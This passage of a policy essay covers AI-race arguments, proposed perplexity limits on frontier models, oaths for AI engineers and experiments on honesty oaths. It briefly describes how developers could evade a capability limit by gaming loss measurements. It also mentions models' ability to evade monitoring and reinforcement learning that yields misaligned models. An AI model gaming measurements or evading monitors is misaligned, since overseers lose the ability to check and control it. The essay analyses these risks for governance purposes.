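2. The developer really is more careful than they are, and will remain so under competitive pressure.
3. Its presence reduces risk, through research, example and influence on policy, by more than its participation adds to the race.
4. Stopping would not persuade rivals or governments to act.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if Alder stops. If Alder continues, its research and example lower that chance by 3 percentage points, but the pressure it puts on its rivals raises it by 2. The chance is then 9 percent, but it would be 11 percent if the pressure added 4 points instead. Nobody knows the real figures, or even whether continuing lowers the risk overall. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the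 field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example without leading, though with less force.

The first premise is weakest for whichever company is ahead. If the leader stops, the frontier does not advance at least until the next company catches up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf sees this as a reason to be suspicious of industry self-regulation, but it also means that Anthropic's own restraint would have delayed the frontier longer than any other company's.

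Amodei gives another version of the argument, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason to stay ahead of them, but it does not by itself justify matching OpenAI's pace. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepts that the lead over those states is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The strongest objection to this argument is that every competitor can make it. Alder can say it must continue because Birch is careless, and Birch can say the same about Alder, but they can't both be the more careful company. A reckless company would also make this argument, so an outsider can't use it to tell which companies are careful. If every company acts on it, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3.

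The argument can still be true despite this objection. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company is worst off if it alone keeps its safeguards. But someone who sincerely believes the argument should want an agreement that binds everybody, which would remove its first premise, and should accept checks on whether the company is as careful as it claims. Amodei has gone some way towards both. Companies also tend to draw more from the argument than it justifies. It is a reasonable case against one developer leaving the field entirely, but a much weaker one against keeping a particular safeguard that causes a few weeks' delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for weeks in the autumn of 2026 and remained at the frontier.

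### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By mid-September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) observe that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, profit and President Trump's opposition hinder a coordinated slowdown.

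OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, still credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes's (2026) short commentary of the same title quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes and that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

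Constantin also points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. In the terms of the game, the proposal contains neither p nor F. It could work among companies that already prefer to hold back if the others do, but it would not restrain one that gains by going ahead anyway. Downes is too harsh in calling it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, because this is a first proposal and a limit that rises over time can still restrain a company today, although OpenAI has not yet said what that limit would be.

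OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, following an article that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published earlier in November. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

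He also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which he thought mattered less than the urgent need for shared safety measures. Such openness makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but it makes sense as a step towards an agreement that others can check.

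### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate" on shared measures. The exchange is a small example of cooperation in repeated play, in which one company gave its rival useful information and the rival did the same. It is only modest evidence of what either would do at a real limit, because disclosing a figure is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

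Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of text. But he has three objections to basing a limit on it, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with his figures.

He first objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

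Kaplan also thinks that a company could evade the limit with almost no downside by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

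Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had reached similar conclusions two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give an extreme example of how to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones might require reading the training code and data. The researchers also note that Pachocki himself had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining.

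Larsen and colleagues also argue that under a limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and get far ahead, so the temptation would grow the longer the agreement lasted. If this raised the game's payoff for dropping alone from 4 to 5, the penalty would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and the weight on the future would have to be at least two thirds instead of a half. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting progress in training methods too. They support a perplexity limit even in its current form, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve it later.

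Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make the limit harder to evade, but also harder to agree on. Anthropic redefined its research threshold twice within five months of introducing it, which shows how much room there is for argument about the last measure. The evaluators Amodei wants inside every company could examine training, and so could do much of the auditing that Larsen and colleagues call for. A company they caught over the limit would still face no agreed penalty.

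## Oaths proposed for technologists

Proposals for an oath rest on the hope that employees might refuse to help a company break its promises, even when the company would gain by it. Scientists wrote such oaths decades before any AI company published a safety framework, mostly out of alarm at nuclear weapons. The later versions for AI developers have many of the same weaknesses.

### Scientists' oaths

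The idea of an oath for scientists predates nuclear weapons. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, mentions Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century novel *New Atlantis*, whose scientists swear to keep secret the inventions they think it best to conceal. Lemarchand found that people proposed new oaths at the highest rate during the Cold War, around 1986, when the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at 70,586. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later counted sixteen twentieth-century oaths for scientists or engineers, most from after 1970.

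The philosopher Karl Popper proposed an oath for science students in a 1968 lecture in Vienna. He chose students because physicians originally swore the Hippocratic oath as apprentices, not as graduates. Students would accept a responsibility to help knowledge grow, respect for other scientists, loyalty to their teachers, and an overriding loyalty to humanity. Popper placed the duties to teachers, which come near the beginning of the classical oath, after the duty to knowledge.

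In 1988, physics students aged 19 to 23 at the University of Buenos Aires helped organise a disarmament symposium that produced an oath. The science faculty was still using it at graduations more than two decades later. *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*, published in The Scientist, reported on a British campaign that began with 19 signatories, three of them Nobel laureates. Such campaigns mostly attract people who already agree, while an oath taken at graduation also reaches students who would not have sought one out.

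The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, when he learned that Germany was not building one. His colleagues finished the bomb without him. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) called for a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists, which he thought would be most valuable to young scientists. He also wanted scientists to expose research whose sponsors hid its purpose, but warned that they might suffer severely for it, as had Mordechai Vanunu, the technician whom Israel imprisoned for revealing its nuclear weapons programme.

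Rotblat also read out an appeal by Hans Bethe, a senior member of the Manhattan Project, for scientists everywhere to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat said the arms race would be over if they all did so. He was right, but getting every scientist to stop is as hard as getting every developer to refuse unethical work, which the argument that no company could find willing developers requires.

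The American student branch of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement that shared Rotblat's prize, took up the idea with a pledge that Rotblat later endorsed. Those who take it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". The pledge is weaker than what Rotblat had asked for, because it contains no duty to report anything and prohibits only intended harm. That leaves out most of the conduct that worries critics of AI companies, since hardly anybody who releases a model with weak safeguards means to hurt people.

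The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected in 2002 that scientists cannot foresee what others will do with their discoveries. In the 1960s, for example, biologists put the nuclei of adult frog cells into eggs to find out whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo develops, and incidentally cloned a frog. Wolpert considered reliable knowledge ethically neutral and thought ethical questions arose only when someone used it to make a product. AI developers make products, so by his standard they have less of an excuse than the frog researchers.

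### Oaths for mathematicians and AI engineers

Müller and colleagues quote an oath that a statistician proposed in 1952 and another that the financial modellers Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott published after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In the second, modellers promise not to give users "false comfort" about a model's accuracy. In 2002 J. P. Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, which had 75 signatories seven years later. In *The case for a Hippocratic oath for information systems professionals*, Prior argued that people in that field seldom discussed how others would use their work.

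In *The Future Computed*, a January 2018 book on AI with a foreword by executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum, Microsoft suggested that coders might one day swear an oath like doctors, but it did not write one. Two months later Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, wrote one by editing Louis Lasagna's 1964 oath for physicians. He changed Lasagna's promise to avoid both overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism into a promise to avoid both excessive optimism and uninformed pessimism about AI. Developers who take the oath also promise to respect people's privacy and to consider whether their work will perpetuate old biases. They promise that their AI will seek to collaborate with people instead of supplanting them, though one programmer may not be able to guarantee this for a product that hundreds of people build.

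In 2019, the mathematician Hannah Fry called for an oath that would commit mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields to pursue only applications that at least do society no harm (Sample, 2019, *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*). She also criticized how mathematics is taught, saying that medical students learn about ethics from the first day, whereas in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best".

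Suskind (2025), a surgeon, proposed the most demanding oath for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, an essay for TIME. She proposed it after watching her son take the physicians' oath at medical school, and called it the "Hinton Oath" after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that people may lose control of AI systems. Engineers who took it would promise to be open about their training data, to ask before each release who benefits and who bears the risks, and not to build systems designed to deceive.

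Engineers who took Suskind's oath would swear not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. A company cannot take back a model's published weights from everyone who has copied them, so the promise, read literally, would stop these engineers from working on an open model such as Meta's Llama. It would slow them a great deal, although Suskind writes that she does not want to do that. She offers her list of promises only as a starting place for people who know the field better, and they would have to decide whether she meant to rule out work on open models.

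In *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to*, a June opinion piece for the news site TechRadar, Thompson (2026) called for the whole technology industry to have its own Hippocratic oath.

### The Oxford Oath

Theologians have done the most sustained work on an oath for AI. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a project based in Oxford University's theology faculty, wrote the Oxford Oath with funding from the John Templeton Foundation. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, a group of Christian academics began the work because engineers in the industry had shown interest, then spent a year discussing it with scientists, philosophers and others.

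The draft oath in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* has a religious and a secular form, either of which people would swear before witnesses. They promise to bring "optimism and caution" to their work, describe it honestly, build with restraint and advance the common good. The clause most relevant to safety is their promise to make their work "governable". An engineer who helped build a model that nobody could shut down would plainly have broken that promise, but a breach of the promise about optimism would be hard to detect.

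An open letter serves as the preamble and deals more directly with conflict between an engineer and an employer. Signatories say they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when it conflicts with the demands of the profession. They also acknowledge that some have much more power than others to speak out. This is realistic, but a signatory who decided it was wiser to keep quiet could easily argue that this was consistent with the letter.

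In June 2026 nobody could yet formally take the oath. Lyndon Drake, an Oxford chaplain and former banker, runs the project day to day. In *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, Drake (2026) explained that because an oath is meant to last, the group would spend some months refining it before forming a fellowship of people who had professed it. People could already sign OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, though signing did not mean swearing the oath. The letter had 97 confirmed signatories in late May, and the AI employees' statement on pacing attracted about twelve times as many that July.

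| Oath | Who would swear it | Avoid harm | Public above self-interest or employer | Refuse or report | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper, 1968 | Science students | Implied by loyalty to humanity | Yes, as an overriding loyalty | Neither is among the three duties | None |
| Rotblat, 1995 | Scientists, especially young ones | Yes, including no work on weapons of mass destruction | Loyalty to mankind as well as to nation | Both | None; voluntary |
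| Student Pugwash pledge | Students | Yes, if the harm is intended | Not stated | Refuse intended harm | None |
| Etzioni, 2018 | AI developers | Yes, by preventing it where possible | Special obligations to all people, not ranked above the employer | Neither | None |
| Suskind, 2025 | AI engineers | Yes | Long-term health of people and planet above short-term gain | Refuse to build uncontrollable or deceptive systems | None |
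| OCTAI, 2026 draft | AI practitioners | Yes, through restraint | The common good, not ranked above the employer | Neither, though the letter mentions voicing conscience | Signatories may question one another |

The Oxford group comes closest to having a means of enforcement. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University Theologians Featured in EL PAÍS* reports that Drake told El País that signatories can question each other when someone's actions contradict the commitment. He sees the oath as adding to the law, not replacing it.

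Only Rotblat clearly asked for a duty to report dangers. The later texts leave it out, which is strange because one engineer can report a danger alone, while a refusal achieves little unless enough colleagues also refuse.

### The case for an oath, step by step

The argument for an oath starts from the claim that the people who build a technology see its dangers first. The mathematician Michael Atiyah made this point at a 1997 meeting where Rotblat repeated his call. He argued that scientists have a greater responsibility than the average citizen because they can interpret complex data, and so have a duty to warn others (Physics World, *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath*, 1997). The claim holds for some risks of AI, since OpenAI's own staff were the first to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

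The comparison with medicine holds less well for harm to particular people because an engineer, unlike a doctor, has no identifiable patient to examine and question. Müller and colleagues describe mathematicians who modelled the spread of Covid-19 in care homes early in the pandemic without asking anyone who worked in one. The mathematicians overestimated how well the homes were shielded from the rest of society and failed to foresee the outbreaks. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) points out that a victim of data science may not know that any harm has occurred, let alone who caused it.

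Responsibility is also divided among many people. At Alder, the invented developer, some people gather training data, others design the training, and others keep the computers running. The ability to help with a biological weapon comes from their combined work, and each can honestly say that their own part was harmless. An oath not to build dangerous systems gives them little guidance unless it also specifies how large a contribution counts as building one.

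Another argument for an oath is that outsiders cannot judge the work, so the public has to rely on the builders' integrity. This has some merit, given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from its August risk report. But knowing how a model works does not qualify someone to decide whether its benefits justify its risks. Wolpert argued that no group of experts should make such decisions alone, since their values may differ from the public's. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. Amodei makes the same kind of argument about authoritarian states.

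Experts also disagree about what benefits the public. Müller and colleagues note that an algorithm can be fair to individuals without being fair to groups, and the reverse. The Oxford letter commits signatories to the view that intelligence does not give AI systems the same moral worth as humans. Thoughtful people disagree about this, and it has little to do with preventing accidents. For *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) interviewed researchers and investors who disagreed about how many oaths there should be. One wanted a single universal text, and another would let people write as many as they liked.

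Wolpert argued that scientists should make their knowledge and its possible applications public and let elected representatives decide. His argument counts against an oath that has engineers decide what society may have, but it supports one that requires them to disclose what they know.

Supporters of an oath add that law is slow. When D'Agostino wrote in June 2022, the EU's AI Act was still a bill. ChatGPT came out that November, and the act entered into force only in August 2024. An oath could in principle cover such a gap, but oaths are also slow to write. Drake's group is deliberately taking its time so that its text will last for centuries, but such a text has to be general, which makes it a poor guide to new dangers. Some critics also fear that an oath would delay better remedies. John Nosta, a health technology adviser, told D'Agostino that an oath seemed more like a "feel good" tactic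 than a practical solution. He preferred legislation and insurance, which societies use to manage fire. UTS objects that an oath implies a few bad people are to blame when the causes are systemic.

Finally, the most attractive part of the argument is that a shared duty would give engineers grounds to refuse. An engineer could cite a sworn duty rather than a personal preference, and colleagues who have sworn the same oath will find it awkward to take over the task. As before, the obstacle is that Alder can hire someone who has not sworn. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing AI engineers, which would remove that option. An oath alone, with only a few dozen scattered signatories, hardly limits whom Alder can hire.

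### Can a company swear an oath?

Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms, wants data scientists to have an oath but calls it insufficient because, as Müller and colleagues quote her, "data scientists are not corporations". UTS asks whether institutions should take an oath too.

Companies can sign pledges too, and D'Agostino reports that 274 companies and organisations had signed a Future of Life Institute pledge on lethal autonomous weapons by 2022. But a company has no conscience, and its managers change. A chief executive could take the oath personally, which would at least make it harder to blame a predecessor. The board could still replace a chief executive whose oath was costing the company money, so he or she would face the same risk of being replaced as an engineer.

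Müller and colleagues recommend that employers and universities write ethical duties into their mission statements, because they can do it quickly and use the disciplinary procedures they already have. OpenAI's experience suggests that such statements are usually too general for anyone to breach.

A company might do more good by promising to protect employees who keep their oaths. The biologist John Sulston suggested an oath for scientists in 2001 partly to protect them from employers who would prefer them not to tell the whole truth. An oath cannot do that alone, but Alder could write into its employment contracts that it will not dismiss or demote anyone for refusing to work on a model that lacks the required safeguards.

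### Protests and resignations

Hardly anyone in the AI industry has sworn such an oath, so the closest evidence comes from employees who protested or left without one.

The 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven achieved the most. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A few days later, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, which it kept until 2025.

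It helped the protesters that they were hard to replace, acted together, and objected to a single contract, so everyone could see whether they had won. The concession also cost Google fairly little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though Google hoped it would lead to larger ones, and the company's annual revenue was over $100 billion. The refusal changed what Google did for some years, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir, and Maven continued.

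In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after that channel had failed.

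They had good reason to ask, because journalists had revealed a few weeks earlier that OpenAI's departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had refused to sign, and believed that this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI abandoned the practice once it became public. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will follow their conscience at great expense without having sworn an oath. But most of his colleagues had signed, and an oath with a duty to report would have required all of them to take the same risk. Unlike an oath, whistleblower laws can reduce that risk.

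CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) describes several departures in February 2026 that are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving. Two of xAI's founders left within a day of each other without a clear explanation, and Musk wrote that a reorganisation had required "parting ways with some people". By contrast, Zoë Hitzig said she left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, because people had confided their medical fears and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, believing it had no ulterior motive. Of these departures, only hers is clearly the kind of refusal an oath might call for. Resigning in protest also has a drawback, because the company loses only one employee and no longer has that critic on its staff.

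OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An engineer who refused work because of an oath could easily end up in a similar dispute, because an employer can often point to another reason for a dismissal.

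Later that month, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its military limits, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March because she thought the company had agreed too hastily. These employees had much less time than the Maven protesters and faced a government that had just shown how it would treat a company that refused.

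### Leaving and staying

Worry about the risks of AI leads some people to join AI companies or stay at them, and others to leave. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, another frontier developer, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as a stated aim. Others refuse to work for any frontier developer because they think each one speeds up the race. All of these people could swear an oath to use their skills to improve human life and sincerely believe they were keeping it.

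Suppose two engineers at Alder have sworn to advance the common good, and the company decides to release its model with the security still missing. One resigns to avoid taking part. The other stays because she maintains the filter and doubts that anyone else would do it as well. The oath is too general for anyone to show that either engineer broke it. Alder could even encourage its staff to take such an oath, since it would reassure recruits who worry about safety and would rarely require them to refuse anything.

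A narrower oath would distinguish between the two engineers. They might swear, for example, not to work on the release of a model that has crossed a capability threshold until its promised safeguards are in place. The engineer who maintains the filter would need an exception for safety work, and many of her colleagues would probably decline to take the oath. Alder could also rewrite the policy that sets the threshold, then release its model without anyone breaking the oath.

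## Experiments on oaths and codes of ethics

Experiments can show whether an oath changes behaviour, unlike the protests and resignations at technology companies. Researchers decide at random who takes the oath, then compare that group with the rest. Most of these experiments have tested whether people tell small lies about money. Two experiments were closer to working life. In one, researchers reminded bankers of an oath they had already sworn, and in the other, researchers showed software developers a code of ethics.

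### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment. Nature Human Behaviour published it in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. The researchers paid 21,506 people in the UK and the US to play an online game. In each of four rounds, players had 30 seconds to sort eight numbers into odd and even, and earned a penny for every second left over. They then reported their earnings and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. Nobody punished a false report. The average player earned 49 pence and so could gain at most 17 pence by lying.

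A control group of 953 people made no promise. Everyone else saw one of 21 oaths, and about 2 percent skipped it. The simplest oath read "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and most of the others added a sentence to it. The researchers randomly assigned people to tick a box or type the oath out, and to do so either before the sorting or just before reporting.

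Tax compliance, the share of real income that people reported, averaged 82.3 percent without an oath and 86.2 percent with one. Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Here are some of the most and least effective oaths, along with the plain one.

| What people declared | Tax compliance | Share who under-reported | Significantly better than no oath? |
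|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Honest information in this study (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Plain oath, and that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Plain oath, and that dishonest reports take money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Plain oath, and that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | Yes |
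| Plain oath, as an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| Plain oath, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| Plain oath, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

The most effective oaths named the act in question, stated the rule or spelled out what a lie would be. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that this works because people like to think of themselves as honest and will lie only if they can excuse it to themselves, which is harder when the promise covers exactly what they are about to do. Appeals to honour, character and trust had little effect, although professional oaths tend to consist of them.

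The winning oath nearly halved the tax lost, from 21.9 percent to 11.6 percent, but almost one in five people who took it still lied. The 8.5-point gain is an estimate from a statistical model. The raw difference is 7.4 points, and adjusting for the likelihood that the best of 21 results is partly luck also gives 7.4.

The evidence that an oath's wording matters is weaker than the evidence that some oaths work. After Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for making 20 comparisons, none of the more elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain one. They also did not test whether the same sentences would work without a promise. The control group read nothing about honesty just before reporting, so a notice that misreporting is forbidden might have worked as well as an oath that said so.

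People were a little more honest when they took the oath just before reporting (87.4 percent compliance) than when they took it before the sorting (85.0 percent). The researchers considered the difference too small to be important, but the two points were only a few minutes apart, whereas someone who swears an oath at graduation may not face a hard decision for years.

Zickfeld and colleagues also asked several groups to predict the results. No group ranked the oaths much better than chance. The correlation between predicted and actual effects, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.07 for the researchers who had designed the oaths and 0.18 for laypeople. The researchers were better at predicting the size of the effects, missing by 3.5 percentage points on average, against 8.8 for laypeople. They knew the effects would be modest but not which oaths would work best. People drafting oaths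 for engineers are probably guessing too, and they could cheaply test several versions first.

Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that researchers should now check the results in other cultures and in the field (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). British tax returns offer a reason for caution. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that taxpayers who file their own returns already tick a box to declare that the information is honest, and that evasion still costs the government an estimated £5 billion a year. That figure might be higher without the box.

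### Earlier laboratory work and a retraction

Earlier research on honesty oaths looked more encouraging than the tax game. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a review of 124 results that found an average effect of 0.27 on a standard scale, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. But journals tend to publish positive results, and correcting for this reduced the average to as little as 0.14. In the tax game, the effect was 0.09 for all oaths together and 0.20 for the best one.

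Small laboratory studies can produce striking results that are hard to rely on. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, one player sent another a message that could be true or false. Without an oath, 56 percent of messages were dishonest, compared with 41 percent with a signed oath to tell the truth. That is a drop of about a quarter, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent limit. The oath had a stronger effect on the number of people who told the truth in both of the games they played, which more than tripled. It more than halved lies that helped the sender at the receiver's expense but had much less effect on lies that benefited both.

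In a famous 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before answering instead of afterwards. Some of the evidence was mileage reported by customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments in which signing first made no difference. A year later, a post on the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data, denied fabricating them.

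The retraction affects the tax game less than it might seem to. The retracted paper compared promising before with promising afterwards, whereas the tax game compared promising with not promising at all. Mazar and Ariely co-wrote the tax-game study with many others, but Zickfeld handled and analysed the data, which anyone can download. The researchers had also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. The main lesson of the retraction is that older, smaller studies that nobody has repeated deserve little weight.

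### Reminding Dutch bankers of their oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in banking to swear or promise, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central". In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested whether a reminder of this oath improves the advice customers get.

Fifty-one professional auditors visited 201 branches of two large Dutch banks, posing as customers who wanted to buy a car for €8,000. Each customer was thinking of borrowing the money but had €12,000 in savings and no particular plans for it. The Dutch institute for household budgeting would advise such a person to keep €3,800 in reserve, which leaves €8,200, enough for the car. Since a loan costs more in interest than savings earn, the customer was better off using the savings, although the bank would benefit more from selling the loan.

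In a third of the visits, the auditor only explained this and asked for advice. In another third, the auditor first mentioned having heard that every bank employee takes the banker's oath, and asked what it was for. In the rest, the auditor complained, without mentioning the oath, that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected its customers' interests.

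| What the auditor asked first | Visits | Adviser recommended the loan more strongly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 31 | 46.3% |
| What the oath is for | 67 | 20 | 29.9% |
| How the bank protects its customers | 67 | 24 | 35.8% |

Asking about the oath reduced the share of advisers who put the loan first by 16.4 percentage points, a relative drop of about 35 percent. Asking about customers' interests produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant.

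All 201 advisers had already sworn the oath, so the study measures only the effect of a reminder. Measuring the effect of the oath itself would require a comparison with similar bankers who had never sworn it. Having sworn it did not stop nearly half of the advisers from favouring the loan when nobody mentioned the oath.

Weitzel and Kirchler's data hardly support their inference that mentioning the oath does more than remind advisers of their customers. The results for the two kinds of reminder differed by only four advisers (20 against 24), which could easily be chance.

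The improvement in the advice was also limited. Eleven fewer advisers put the loan first after the question about the oath, but nine more recommended the loan and the savings equally. The number who favoured the savings, the better option for the customer, rose only from 33 to 35. A finer measure, the strength of the recommendation for the loan minus that for the savings, hardly changed. The public registration filed in advance, *Moral nudges and financial advice* (Kirchler and Weitzel, 2019), lists the outcome only as the financial advice given, without specifying which measure would count most. Since one measure showed an effect and the other did not, the result is less secure than the headline figure suggests.

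It is unclear why the question worked. When Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 financial professionals for the likeliest explanation, 48 percent chose a sense of moral obligation or a reminder of the customer's interests, 30 percent the risk of a complaint, and 20 percent the impression that the customer was financially literate. Some of the effect may therefore come from fear of a penalty from the body that enforces the oath. The question may also have worked by surprising the advisers.

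The researchers asked 122 Dutch officials who work on financial policy and regulation to predict the results before they were known. On a scale from −6 (strongly for the savings) to +6 (strongly for the loan), the officials expected the question about the oath to move the average advice from 0.77 to −0.75, a shift of 1.5 points. The actual shift was 0.2 points, from −0.36 to −0.55. A sample of 502 working people in the Netherlands also overestimated the shift, but by less, predicting 0.6 points. Weitzel and Kirchler speculate that regulators may want to believe both that bankers misbehave and that their own measures work. Governments that consider an oath for AI developers may overestimate its effect in the same way.

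### A code of ethics for software developers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested people whose work is closer to AI development. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing professionals, had just updated its code of ethics, which it describes as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and were given a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

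Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most of which the researchers had adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted online. The scenarios involved issues such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting a problem. In each, people chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. This was still true when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least half a minute on the page.

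The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (71 percent) chose one of the actions, compared with 28 of the 56 who had not (50 percent). That gap is wider than the one in the Dutch banks, but it was not statistically significant after correction for testing 11 scenarios. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so McNamara and colleagues tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. Nobody in either group promised to follow the code.

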